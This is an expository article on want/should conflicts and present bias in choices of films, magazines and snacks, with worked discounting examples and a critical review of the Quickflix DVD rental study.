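# Want and Should Choices in Film, Video and Media Consumption Records

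## Wants, shoulds and choices made ahead of time

On Monday a woman hears about a documentary on the 2008 banking crisis and saves it to her streaming watchlist for the weekend. On Friday evening she scrolls past it and plays a comedy. The documentary stays on her list, and the following week she saves another one.

Saving the documentary was an advance choice, made for a later time, while playing the comedy was an immediate one. If she ranked the documentary above the comedy on Monday and below it on Friday, economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal. Preferences for films tend to reverse in this direction. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman reported in 1999 that people chose serious films more often for a later day than for the same day. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) found signs of the same pattern in the records of Quickflix, an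 Australian company that mailed DVDs to its subscribers.

The usual explanation is present bias, which leads people to give extra weight to the present over everything later and so drop their plans when the time comes. There are other explanations, and which one is right matters to any service that ranks titles for its users. The service has to decide which choices to treat as evidence of what a person likes, and this viewer chose different films on Monday and Friday.

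### Want items and should items

The terms "want" and "should" come from research on self-control. Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) described a "want/should conflict" between what people feel like doing and what they believe they ought to do. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) defined the two terms for pairs of options. The want item gives more satisfaction than the should item while the person is consuming it, but less in total over all later periods, discounted at an ordinary, low rate.

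Both conditions have to hold. A film that is duller than a blockbuster tonight and leaves nothing behind tomorrow is no should item, just a worse film. Their own example sets an action blockbuster against a History Channel documentary. The blockbuster is more exciting to sit through, and the documentary is likelier to contain something of use later, in conversation, in impressing one's boss, perhaps even in making better decisions. (That last one may be asking a lot of the History Channel.)

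"Want" and "should" are relative labels. A nature series is a should item next to *Jurassic Park* and very probably a want item next to *Shoah*, the nine-hour documentary about the Holocaust. Researchers also use the labels as shorthand for whole genres, and other writers refer to virtues and vices, utilitarian and hedonic goods, or highbrow and lowbrow films. All of these uses suggest a fixed property of the film, which the definition doesn't require.

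The should item also doesn't have to be the better choice. Suppose a comedy gives 6 units of satisfaction on the night and 1 afterwards, while an earnest drama gives 2 on the night and 4 afterwards. The drama is the should item, but the comedy is the better film to watch because it gives 7 units in total and the drama gives 6. Milkman and colleagues make this point directly after their definition, and Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues repeat it in a later review, *Want-Should Conflict*. It needs repeating because the word "should" strongly suggests otherwise. Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues also concede that a definition based on satisfaction leaves out craving, which some psychologists treat as central to wanting something.

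### How discounting produces a reversal

Economists describe how a person values present and future satisfaction with a discount function, which is a list of weights, one for each length of delay. To value a plan, the person multiplies each future satisfaction by the weight for its delay and adds up the results. In the traditional model, exponential discounting, each period of delay multiplies value by the same factor δ (delta), usually a little below 1, so the weights are 1, δ, δ², δ³ and so on.

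Someone with these weights can be very impatient, but she doesn't change her mind just because time passes. Bringing two films a day closer divides both totals by the same δ, so the larger total stays larger. Cheung (2024) points out in *Time Preference* that differences in this kind of patience explain why some people make more near-sighted choices in general. These differences are no reason to expect temptation or a broken plan.

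Broken plans are common, though. In a 1983 experiment that Milkman and colleagues describe, most people preferred a hypothetical $50 at once to $100 in six months, but most also preferred $100 in eighteen months to $50 in twelve, even though the extra wait is six months in both cases. In 1997 Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* modelled this pattern by adding a factor, β (beta), which lies between 0 and 1 and applies to every period except the present. The weights become 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³. If β equals 1, they are the same as in the exponential model. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Laibson took the function from Phelps and Pollak, who had used it in 1968 to describe how one generation values the welfare of the next.

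Laibson used β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 for a graph, which gives weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Delaying a pleasure from today to tomorrow reduces its value by about 41%, and delaying it another day reduces it by a further 1%. So on Monday, the difference between Friday and Saturday is only about 1%, but by Friday it has grown to 41% because Friday is now the present.

Milkman and colleagues apply the model to two Steven Spielberg films, the dinosaur adventure *Jurassic Park* and the Holocaust drama *Schindler's List*. They explain the example in words, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose δ is 1, so that all discounting comes from β, and β is 0.5.

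| | While watching | Afterwards | Value in advance | Value on the night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jurassic Park* | 6 | 2 | 0.5 × (6 + 2) = 4 | 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 |
| *Schindler's List* | 3 | 7 | 0.5 × (3 + 7) = 5 | 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5 |

When the viewer chooses in advance, both the pleasure of watching and whatever comes afterwards are in the future. β halves all four numbers, so *Schindler's List* still wins, as it would by 10 to 8 without discounting. On the night, the pleasure of watching is immediate and keeps its full weight, while β still halves whatever comes afterwards. *Jurassic Park* now wins by 7 to 6.5, although neither the films nor what she knows about them has changed.

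The bias is strong enough to make the viewer choose *Jurassic Park* on the night if 6 + 2β is greater than 3 + 7β, which simplifies to 3 > 5β, or β below 0.6. The 3 is the want item's lead during the film, and the 5 is the should item's lead afterwards. For any such pair, the viewer breaks the plan when β is smaller than the first lead divided by the second. If that ratio is above 1, the viewer prefers the want item in advance too, and so never plans to watch the should item.

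Present bias can therefore push a viewer in only one direction. She may save a documentary for later and then play a comedy instead, but not the reverse. If records showed many people saving light films for the weekend and then watching serious ones, that would be hard for the theory to explain.

Impatience alone can lead to the same choice on Friday. Suppose a viewer has no present bias (β = 1) but discounts the period after the film by a δ of 0.5. On Friday she also values the films at 7 and 6.5 and plays *Jurassic Park*, but she would have picked it on Monday too. Watching only comedies, however many, is therefore not evidence of present bias.

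A δ that low isn't believable over a few days. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, consider someone who discounts exponentially and cares 1% less about tomorrow than about today. After a year the weight falls to 0.99^365, or 0.026, so this person would care roughly forty times as much about today as about the same day next year, which nobody does. Setting δ to 1 loses almost no accuracy over the short gap between saving a film and watching it.

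The value of β is a more serious concern. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 0.643 to 0.857, entirely above 0.6. At β = 0.75 the viewer in the table keeps to her plan, by 8.25 to 7.5. She would break it only if her bias were stronger than average or the two films were closer in value. Laibson used a closer pair in a lecture, *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010). *Four Weddings and a Funeral* gives 7 on the night and nothing later, *Schindler's List* gives 4 and 4, and the plan fails at any β below 0.75. The pooled figure may be somewhat too high for films, since it includes studies of unpleasant effort, where Cheung and colleagues found weaker present bias than for things people consume.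 Still, if the average viewer's β is near 0.75, most plans should hold, and present bias should overturn them mainly when the films are close in value.

Films have one advantage over money for testing how people discount the future. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that discounting depends on when people get satisfaction, and the date of a payment is a poor guide to that. Someone who takes $50 today may not spend it until the summer. People enjoy a film while they watch it, and with a flat monthly subscription, no payment is due at that moment to complicate the choice.

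They also distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee their own change of mind, from naive people, who don't. A naive viewer saves *Schindler's List* expecting to watch it, and can repeat this every week for a year without watching it. A sophisticated viewer either doesn't save it or looks for a way to commit herself to watching it, such as inviting a friend over to see it. A long list of unwatched serious films seems more like a sign of naivety, though the list alone isn't enough to tell.

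Psychologists mostly prefer hyperbolic discounting, a smoother curve in which the weight on a delay of x days is 1/(1 + kx) and k measures impatience. For film records, the important difference is that a viewer can change her mind days before the viewing. Let k be 0.1, and suppose that the satisfaction after each film arrives ten days after the viewing. On the night, the values are again 7 for the other film and 6.5 for *Schindler's List*. Ten days earlier, *Schindler's List* leads by 3.83 to 3.67, and the two are level five days before the viewing. If film night is Saturday, this viewer has changed her mind by Thursday, whereas a quasi-hyperbolic viewer keeps to her plan until it is time to watch. O'Donoghue and Rabin believe the quasi-hyperbolic version is closer to the psychology, but admit that few studies compare the two directly.

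### Two selves, and near and distant events

Another tradition explains the conflict by dividing the person in two. In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled an individual as a far-sighted planner and a myopic doer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counted the model among Thaler's main contributions in its background paper for his economics prize. Bazerman and his co-authors similarly described a want self and a should self. On this view, a documentary saved by the planner may go unwatched because the doer chooses what to watch in the moment.

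The two-system account resembles the simple discounting model with β, but it also implies that anything that weakens the planner should shift the choice, even when the timing stays the same. Shiv and Fedorikhin tested this in 1999 by having people memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those with seven digits to remember, 63% took the cake, against 42% of those with two digits. Everyone was choosing for the same moment, so a fixed β can't account for the gap.

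By the same reasoning, a viewer worn out by work might choose differently on Friday night than on Sunday morning, even though both choices are immediate. It is hard to tell whether the viewer's planner was weak or their tastes had changed, since a tired person may get less out of *Schindler's List*. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that when present bias seems to vary between settings, what people enjoy and what constrains them have often changed too.

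A third explanation is construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in *Temporal Construal*. They proposed that people think of distant events in terms of a few abstract features and of near ones in terms of concrete, incidental detail. Someone planning to watch *Schindler's List* in two weeks might think of it as an important film about the Holocaust, but on the night they might think more about the fact that it lasts over three hours and it is already nine o'clock. Rogers and Bazerman found some support for this theory in a study of public policies that people felt they should back but did not want, such as a rise in petrol prices to cut pollution. People backed the policies more strongly when they would start in the distant future, and a shift towards abstract thinking accounted for part of the difference.

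The theory has since fared poorly in replications. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) repeated one of its founding experiments as part of a project across 78 laboratories. They had 2,941 people choose between an abstract and a concrete description of each of 19 activities. People who imagined the activities in the distant future chose the abstract description 9.41 times on average, and people who imagined them in the near future chose it 9.09 times. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original experiment. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference paper, reported that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies in the field failed to replicate.

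Defenders of the theory, in a commentary on the 78-laboratory project, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blame the project's result on inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations. Their reanalysis and new study both show an effect of time. Even so, an effect near 0.08 is too small to explain much of the difference between Monday's film and Friday's. The narrower idea that thinking abstractly about a film favours the should item, whatever the date, remains open because Calderon's project did not test it.

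### What the records contain

Detecting a preference reversal requires the same person's ranking of the same titles at two different times. Cheung describes a laboratory version in which the experimenter asks participants about their preferences for a future date, then asks again on that date. This is the most direct test of present bias, but it is laborious, and some participants drop out before the second session. Film services unintentionally collect similar data every day, though each kind of record captures a different part of the comparison.

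A rental queue is the ordered list from which a postal DVD service sends a customer the next film. Milkman and colleagues explain in their rental study that a customer on the most popular Quickflix plan paid a flat monthly fee and could keep up to three discs at home for as long as she liked, with no late fees. When she returned one, the company sent the film at the top of her queue, or the next one down if that was out of stock. Adding a film to the queue was therefore a choice made in advance, with the small drawback that an unwatched disc took up one of her three places. The company's data include the dates on which each film was sent and returned, but not the date on which it was watched. A researcher has to infer that from the holding time, the number of days a customer keeps a disc, though she may keep it for a week after watching it.

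A watchlist is a list of titles that a person saves for later on a streaming service or film site. Saving a title is free and doesn't oblige the person to watch it. It also doesn't displace another title, so an entry is weaker evidence of a plan than a high position in a rental queue. Some people will save a film because they plan to watch it on Saturday, and others only so they don't forget the title. The list alone can't show whether a person later saw the film at a friend's house.

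The immediate choice shows up most clearly in a viewing log, a service's record of what was played, when and for how long. But several people may share an account, and the log omits titles a viewer considered and passed over. It also omits the viewer's satisfaction after the film, which half of the want/should definition depends on. The entry for *Schindler's List* is the same whether the viewer thinks about it for a month or forgets it by the next morning.

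Recommender systems, the software that decides which titles a user sees first, also use these records. In the simplest case, a recommender predicts some quantity, called the recommender objective, for each title and user, then sorts the titles by it. The objective could be the chance that the user clicks on a title, how many minutes she will watch, or the rating she will give it afterwards. Clicks, plays and hours watched are measures of engagement, and they come almost entirely from immediate choices.

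For the viewer in the table, the ranking depends on the system's objective. A system would put *Jurassic Park* first if it ranked films by the chance that she plays them tonight, and *Schindler's List* first if it ranked them by the chance that she saves them for later. Both sets of predictions can be equally accurate. A designer could also add the two chances together, but would then have to decide how much weight to give a save relative to a play.

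## Early evidence from a film-choice experiment and magazine prices

The idea of looking for present bias in DVD rentals came from a laboratory experiment. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people pick real films to watch on different days, and compared the choices they made in advance with those they made on the day.

They called the light films vices and the serious ones virtues. They defined a vice as something that gives a small reward at once but does large harm later, and a virtue as something that requires a small sacrifice at once but gives a large reward later. These labels fit cigarettes better than comedies. *More on Netflix* (Farrell, 2004) includes an email from a reader, Hunt Stilwell, who had always had trouble with the labels because both kinds of film have about the same downside for the viewer, apart perhaps from some wasted time.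 His complaint about the vocabulary is fair, but it doesn't affect the want/should definition, which doesn't require the comedy to do any harm.

### Three films from a list of 24

Milkman and colleagues write in their 2008 review that each participant could rent three films, one for each of three dates, from a list of 14 highbrow and 10 lowbrow titles. According to the popular psychology blog You Are Not So Smart (2010), the highbrow films included *The Piano* and *Schindler's List*, and the lowbrow ones included *Mrs. Doubtfire* and *Sleepless in Seattle*. The experimenters randomly assigned people to choose all three films at once or to choose one at a time, each on the day of the rental. Those who chose one at a time rented significantly more lowbrow films.

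Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had much the same tastes, so the difference must come from how they chose. The result implies that some people who planned a serious film would have picked a light one on the day, but it can't show which people, because nobody chose twice for the same evening.

The often-quoted percentages from the experiment appear in Laibson's 2010 lecture, where 66% of people chose a lowbrow film for the same night, 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. The blog You Are Not So Smart instead gives highbrow shares of 44%, 63% and 71%, which would make the lowbrow share for the first film 56%, ten points below Laibson's figure, and leave the other two the same. The blog also puts two days between films, where Laibson has a week. The original paper's abstract contains no percentages, and neither account includes the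 number of participants, so the margin of error is unknown. Even with the blog's lower figure for the first film, the lowbrow share falls by 19 points between the first film and the second.

Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, only tonight's film benefits from being in the present, so the lowbrow share should drop once, between tonight and the next date, and then stay level. In Laibson's figures, it drops by 29 points and then by 8. The second drop could be noise, or it could reflect the smoother hyperbolic curve, in which a film two weeks away still differs a little from one a week away.

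The order could also have a cause unrelated to discounting. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, describe earlier research in which people who scheduled several experiences together put the least attractive first and the best last. Someone who thinks *Schindler's List* is the best film on the list might save it for the final date for that reason alone.

### Variety in advance choices

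People who choose several things at once also tend to choose different things. *Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) starts from an experiment in which Itamar Simonson had students choose snacks for three separate days. When they chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% when they chose on each day. A later study of families' yogurt purchases showed the same pattern, and large orders often included unusual flavours that the family never bought separately. Read and Loewenstein coined the term "diversification bias" for people's tendency to plan more variety than they will want when the time comes.

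The experimenters first looked for sensible reasons to plan variety. People might be unsure what they like and want to spread the risk, or they might want to try unfamiliar snacks to learn about them. If so, letting them taste everything beforehand should reduce the variety they choose. People who chose day by day might also have wanted variety but forgotten what they had already eaten, so the experimenters told one group about all three choices at the start and reminded them of their earlier picks. The results did not support any of these explanations.

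Read and Loewenstein concluded that two mechanisms were mostly responsible. In choice bracketing, people treat choices made together as a portfolio and pick a variety, but take their favourite when they make a single choice. In time contraction, people plan as though the gaps between occasions were much shorter than they are.

Time contraction is easy to mistake for present bias. Suppose a viewer values a comedy at 6 and a drama at 4, but a second comedy on the same evening at only 3. If she watches both films tonight, she should choose one of each, for a total of 10 rather than 9. If she watches the second film next week, her appetite for comedy will have recovered, so two comedies are worth 12 and the mixture only 10. A viewer who contracts time ignores the gap and plans the drama for next week, but when the day arrives she plays a comedy. A present-biased viewer would make the same choices,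 but this viewer gives no extra weight to the present.

A viewer with the opposite tastes would plan a comedy for variety and then watch another drama, a reversal that present bias can't produce. In a group that mostly prefers light films, however, the two kinds of viewer don't offset each other. Suppose two-thirds of people would choose three light films if they chose day by day, and one-third would choose three serious ones. If everyone instead chose in advance and swapped one film for the other kind, the share of serious films would rise from 33% to 44% without any present bias.

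Read and colleagues knew about this problem. They predicted that discounting would make advance choices more highbrow and that the taste for variety would make them more mixed. Both predictions were confirmed. But because people who chose on the day mostly took lowbrow films, extra variety would also have made the advance choices more highbrow. The first result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of discounting.

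The overall share of highbrow films chosen is weak evidence for present bias. If Laibson's percentages describe people who chose all three films at one sitting, as his dates suggest, that share averaged 56%, or 59% with the blog's figure for the first film. Because 58% of the films on the list were highbrow, people choosing at random would have ended up with about the same mix. But random choice doesn't explain why people put the light films first, and neither does a taste for variety by itself, so the order is better evidence for present bias.

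*You Are Not So Smart* describes another condition, in which people had to watch all three films back to back. They were 13 times less likely to include *Schindler's List*. They still chose three films at once, but the delay was removed, which gave them even more reason to want variety. This seems to be further evidence against the variety explanation, although few people would want to follow a film as long as *Schindler's List* with two more, whatever their β.

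In the paper's second experiment, people chose between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw instead of between films, and both predictions held again. This makes it less likely that the film result depends on something peculiar to highbrow films, such as subtitles or the wish to seem cultured. But participants again chose several tickets at once or one at a time, so the problem of variety remains.

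A 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Laibson also covers, avoids the problem of variety by asking people to choose only one snack. When they chose for the following week, 74% took fruit, but when they chose something to eat at once, 70% took chocolate. This is stronger evidence that timing matters. However, the experiment was about food, and hunger can make people want chocolate in a way that probably has no equivalent for films such as *Sleepless in Seattle*.

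In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) treat choosing highbrow films in advance as a deliberate commitment to better viewing. This assumes that the participants were aware of their own present bias. A naive viewer who expects to be in the mood for *The Piano* next week would make the same choice. Ariely and Wertenbroch's own study gives stronger evidence of commitment. Students could set binding deadlines for three papers, with a 1% grade penalty for each day late, and only 27% put all three deadlines on the last day of class. The others gave up time they could have kept without penalty, whereas choosing *The Piano* in advance involves no comparable sacrifice.

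### Expecting to choose again

People choosing a film usually know that they will choose another one soon. Khan and Dhar tested whether this affects their current choice. They offered 80 undergraduates a free rental for the current weekend, from a list of four highbrow and four lowbrow films. Half the students expected to choose again a week later, while the rest knew only about this choice. No second choice followed, and everyone received a $5 Blockbuster coupon. Among the students who expected another choice, 80% chose a lowbrow film, compared with 57.5% of the others. With 40 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 42 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain.

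Both groups were choosing for the same weekend. In the simple discounting model, next week's film doesn't affect which of tonight's films is worth more, so β can't explain the difference. Khan and Dhar's explanation is that people feel less guilty about choosing a vice if they expect to choose a virtue next time.

A desire for variety could also explain this result, since someone who wants one film of each kind might start with the light one. To test this, Khan and Dhar ran a similar experiment with magazines over two weeks. They offered 60 women on an MBA course a choice of *The Economist*, *Fortune* and two lowbrow titles. In the first week, 83% of those who expected to choose again took a lowbrow magazine, against 53% of those who didn't. If the first group had been planning a balance, they should have taken fewer lowbrow magazines than the second group a week later. Instead they took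 more, at 53% against 40%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with 30 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest attempt at balance.

In a further experiment, Khan and Dhar compared plans with choices more directly. They asked some women which magazine they would want the following week, and had others choose when that week came. Of the first group, 67% predicted a highbrow magazine, but only 36% of the second group took one. These results closely resemble Laibson's figures for the film experiment, in which 63% chose a highbrow film for the next week and 34% chose one for the same night. However, the magazine predictions weren't binding, and the women gave up nothing by making them.

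Khan and Dhar also ran an experiment with snacks, in which they varied what people expected to happen next. When women were offered a single choice between a large cookie and a plain fat-free yogurt, 47.5% took the cookie. This rose to 70% when they expected the same choice a week later, and to 90% when they were told next week's snack would be the yogurt. If films work the same way, having *Schindler's List* on a watchlist could make a viewer more likely to play a comedy tonight. The same effect could have influenced the 1999 experiment. People who chose three films at once knew when they picked the first that two more were coming, so some of the lowbrow choices for the first night may reflect relief from guilt instead of present bias.

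Khan and Dhar borrowed their definitions of highbrow and lowbrow from the 1999 experiment, but their film study didn't replicate it, because everyone chose for the same weekend. When Milkman and colleagues listed the laboratory evidence on film choice in 2009, they cited the 1999 experiment and a 2007 study by Khan, but no direct replication with the same three dates and both ways of choosing. Experiments on construal level theory replicated poorly in other laboratories, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages from a single film experiment.

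### Magazine prices

In 2005 the economists Sharon Oster and Fiona Scott Morton looked for present bias outside the laboratory, in the prices of American magazines. Subscribers choose in advance, paying for issues they will read later, while newsstand buyers make an immediate choice. If people value should items more highly in advance and want items more highly on the spot, publishers can charge relatively more for should magazines by subscription and for want magazines at the newsstand.

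A celebrity weekly might give a reader $6 worth of pleasure while she reads it and nothing afterwards, while an investment magazine might give her $2 worth at the time and $4 worth later. As in the film example, β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

| | While reading | Afterwards | Worth at the newsstand | Worth in advance | Newsstand ÷ advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity weekly | $6 | $0 | $6 | 0.5 × 6 = $3 | 2 |
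| Investment magazine | $2 | $4 | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = $4 | 0.5 × (2 + 4) = $3 | 1.33 |

The reader would pay $3 an issue for either subscription. At the newsstand, she would pay $6 for the celebrity weekly and $4 for the investment magazine. If a magazine gives a benefit of v during reading and b afterwards, the ratio of what she would pay at the newsstand to what she would pay per issue by subscription is (v + βb) / [β(v + b)]. This ratio equals 1/β for a magazine with no later benefit and falls to 1 for a magazine whose benefit all comes later. Without present bias, β is 1 and the ratio is 1 for every magazine. Present bias therefore predicts a lower ratio of newsstand price to subscription price for should magazines than for want magazines.

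Milkman and colleagues report that Oster and Scott Morton found this pattern in about 300 magazines. Laibson illustrates it with two of them, *People*, which has a high newsstand price relative to its subscription price, and *Foreign Affairs*, which has a low one. *People* sells disproportionately at newsstands and *Foreign Affairs* disproportionately by subscription, so readers tend to buy each magazine in the relatively expensive way. One would expect the opposite if the price ratios reflected only the cost of printing and delivery.

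But readers could behave this way without present bias. A traveller with two hours to fill may pay a high price for *People* at the station and have no use for it at home. Someone who reads *Foreign Affairs* for work wants every issue, and her employer may be paying. A magazine that earns most of its money from advertising might also sell subscriptions cheaply to enlarge its audience. If celebrity magazines depend more on advertising, they will have the higher price ratio even if their readers have no present bias. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences between magazines, but it is hard to be sure they have found them all.

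Even if present bias explains the prices, they don't show whether readers are aware of it. The reader in the table values the celebrity weekly more when it is in front of her, and she isn't trying to resist it. Another reader might know that she will waste an evening on *People* whenever it is in the house, and so refuse to subscribe without a large discount. Both readers would give *People* a high ratio of newsstand to subscription price. Klaus Wertenbroch found a similar pattern in supermarkets in 1998, when he compared 30 want goods with 30 matched should goods. The want goods had steeper quantity discounts, which makes sense if shoppers are wary of stocking up on things that tempt them.

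Milkman and colleagues object that studies of this kind examine outcomes at least one step removed from individual choices. A publisher sets one newsstand price, and the people who pay it may never have considered subscribing. The prices can't show whether the same reader values *The Economist* more when she subscribes than when an issue arrives. It would help to know how many subscribers never open their copies.

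## What a DVD rental queue showed

Postal DVD rental records reflect individual choices more directly than magazine prices do. Milkman and colleagues obtained four months of records from Quickflix, a postal DVD service, which let them compare the films a customer ranked highly in her queue with those she seemed to watch first once the discs arrived.

### Renting and watching

Quickflix was the second-largest online DVD rental company in Australia and offered more than 15,000 titles. To ensure that everyone faced the same incentives, Milkman and colleagues studied only customers on its popular three-disc plan, which had no late fees. Quickflix paid the postage, and swapping one disc for another usually took two days. Between 1 March and 30 June 2006, 4,474 customers on the plan rented 101,545 discs, an average of 22.7 each. They kept each disc for an average of 12 days, and 90% of discs were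 kept for between 4 and 32 days. The researchers also had the return dates of discs that came back after June, so the longest holding times aren't cut short.

Customers make the advance choice when they rank the films in their queue. Netflix began with the same kind of service in the United States, and its staff wrote in a blog post that DVD selection is "distant in time from viewing" and that people choose carefully because an exchange takes more than a day (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Netflix Recommendations Getting More Personal (NFLX)*, 2012). Customers make the immediate choice when they pick which of the discs at home to watch that night. Quickflix had no record of those picks, so Milkman and colleagues assumed that customers returned films in the order they watched them.

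A queue can reflect last-minute impulses as well as advance planning. In comments on Farrell's 2004 blog post, one Netflix subscriber said that a lowbrow film could jump to the top of the queue just before a shipment, while depressing films that one ought to see sank to the bottom and might never ship. A study of returns misses these changes of mind because they happen before any disc goes out. Another subscriber rearranged her queue so that she never had more than one "virtue" film at home. In a third household, an eight-year-old daughter ran the queue and let her parents have a grown-up film about every third time. A "customer" in the Quickflix data is an account, and the person who ordered its queue may not have been the one who chose what to watch.

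Milkman and colleagues derived two predictions from present bias. Customers would keep a film longer the more of a "should" item it was. They would also be more likely to return two films out of order if the one they ranked first was more of a "should" item than the other.

The prediction about order is the stricter test. A woman who always prefers comedies to documentaries, whether she is planning ahead or choosing for tonight, could keep a documentary at home for a month without ever changing her mind. Every new comedy she hears about would go to the top of her queue, arrive two days later and get watched first. But she would return two films out of order only if she had ranked the documentary above the comedy in her queue and then, apparently, watched the comedy first.

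### Scoring the films

To test either prediction, the researchers needed to place each film on a scale from want to should. They gave each film a should-minus-want score, its average rating as a should item minus its average rating as a want item.

The ratings came from an earlier project, in which 145 Americans received $15 each to rate 60 films chosen at random from a set of 1,040. The raters were 25 years old on average, and 70% of them were women. They read each film's description on the Netflix website and rated the film twice from 1 to 7, once as a want item and once as a should item. Quickflix stocked 500 of the films, and an average of 8.6 people had rated each of these.

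Milkman's doctoral thesis, *Studies of Intrapersonal Conflict and its Implications* (2009), reproduces the instructions given to raters. They defined a "want" DVD as one that someone would choose to see purely for enjoyment, and a "should" DVD as one that someone would feel compelled to watch, perhaps to improve their mind or because people they hoped to impress had recommended it. Raters had to imagine someone who had just picked out the film in a video shop and judge that person's motives, ignoring whether they themselves wanted to see it.

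The should score measures something closer to a film's reputation for worthiness than to its long-term benefit, so it doesn't quite match the want/should definition, which depends on satisfaction and not on motives. A documentary that is gripping from the first minute could still get a high should rating because it has a reputation for being good for you. A film that viewers feel they ought to see could also get a high rating, even if it bores them and they have forgotten it by the next morning.

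The payment scheme may have strengthened this tendency. A rater's "accuracy" rose each time her rating came within one point of the film's average, and the most accurate 20% earned a $10 bonus. This rewarded raters for guessing what everyone else would put, which probably encouraged them to rate the genre more than the film. Milkman and colleagues checked for this by having five research assistants rate all 500 films for a flat $120 each. The assistants' average scores correlated at 0.68 with the original ones, and the study's main results were much the same with either set.

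The raters often disagreed. Only about a fifth of the variation in individual scores came from differences between films (an intraclass correlation of 0.21), and the rest came from people scoring the same film differently. Averaging over eight or nine people removes much of this noise, but the averages have an estimated reliability of 0.70, so about 30% of their variation is still noise.

Subtracting one rating from the other also loses information. A film with two 6s gets the same score as a film with two 2s, although there is no reason to expect customers to keep the two discs for the same length of time. Many films must have been high on both ratings or low on both, because the correlation between want and should ratings was only weakly negative (−0.22).

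Even with perfect ratings, a wider gap between two films' scores wouldn't necessarily make a reversal more likely. In the discounting model, a reversal depends on the ratio of the want item's lead during the film to the should item's lead afterwards, but the gap in scores corresponds to the sum of these leads. For *Jurassic Park* and *Schindler's List*, the leads were 3 and 5, a gap of 8, and the viewer with a β of 0.5 changed her mind. If the leads were 1 and 9, the gap would be 10, but she would keep to her plan.

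The raters had seen descriptions of about 3% of the 17,258 films in Quickflix's database, which left nearly 17,000 unrated. Milkman and colleagues ran a regression on the 500 rated films to predict a film's score from its attributes in the database: genre, age, Australian classification, average customer rating, time since release on DVD, number of films from the same studio and length of title. The documentary label added 1.95 points to a film's score and the drama label added 0.48, while comedy subtracted 0.83 and horror 1.01. Each year since the film's release in cinemas added about 0.02. Together, the attributes explained 44% of the variation in the average scores. The researchers then used the same formula to score every film in the database and rescaled the results so that one unit equals one standard deviation across the library.

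After this step, a film's score depends only on its attributes. Two French dramas from the same year get almost the same score, even if one is a farce mislabelled as a drama. The highest score in the library went to *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning Australian documentary from 1942 about the fighting in Papua New Guinea. Its age alone added about 1.4 points compared with a new release. But it is a nine-minute newsreel, so watching it must be among the smallest sacrifices of time in the catalogue. The lowest score went, more plausibly, to *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science fiction horror film.

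When Milkman and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the research assistants' ratings, the two sets of scores for the full library had a correlation of 0.93. The correlation of 0.68 from before the extrapolation is a better guide to how well the two groups agreed. Both sets of full-library scores are built from the same list of attributes, so they will tend to agree on any film from a given genre and decade, even where both are wrong.

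Statisticians have since studied what happens when a predicted score like this is used to explain something else. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, show that errors in the score bias the estimated effect, often towards zero. In some of their simulations the estimate was close to half the true value, but in others it was well above the true value. When they corrected for the errors in a study of speeches in the German parliament, most of the effects grew by 50 to 100%. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, find that the usual confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the estimate is accurate.

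Bias in the Quickflix scores could make the effect look too small or too large. The formula has more than 30 coefficients estimated from only 500 films, and random errors in them would tend to make the effect look too small. But old films have high scores, so if customers keep them longer for some reason unrelated to worthiness, the analysis would count that extra time as an effect of being a should item, and the effect would look too large.

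### Holding time

The researchers compared each film only with others that the same customer had rented. Otherwise, if slow customers happened to like documentaries, documentaries would seem to slow people down. They also adjusted for the film's length, its position in the queue when it was mailed, how long it had been in the queue, how many discs the customer had rented since January, and the day and week of mailing.

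After these adjustments, customers kept a film 2% longer for each standard deviation increase in its score. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.7% to 2.4%, so there is little doubt that some difference exists. But 2% of the average 12-day holding time is only about six hours.

Milkman and colleagues calculate that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17% (about a day and a half) longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a 2005 science fiction film with one of the lowest scores in the library. At 2% per standard deviation, a 17% difference requires a gap of between seven and eight standard deviations, and hardly anyone chooses between films that far apart. In the pairs of rentals that the researchers used for their other test, the gap between the two films' scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.5%, or seven hours, in how long a customer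 keeps a film.

In the same regression, customers kept a disc 1.7% longer for every ten they had already rented that year, so a modest loss of enthusiasm for the service mattered nearly as much as a difference of one standard deviation on the want/should scale. An extra hour of running time added less than 1% to how long they kept a disc, which is surprising if people put off serious films because they seem too long for an evening.

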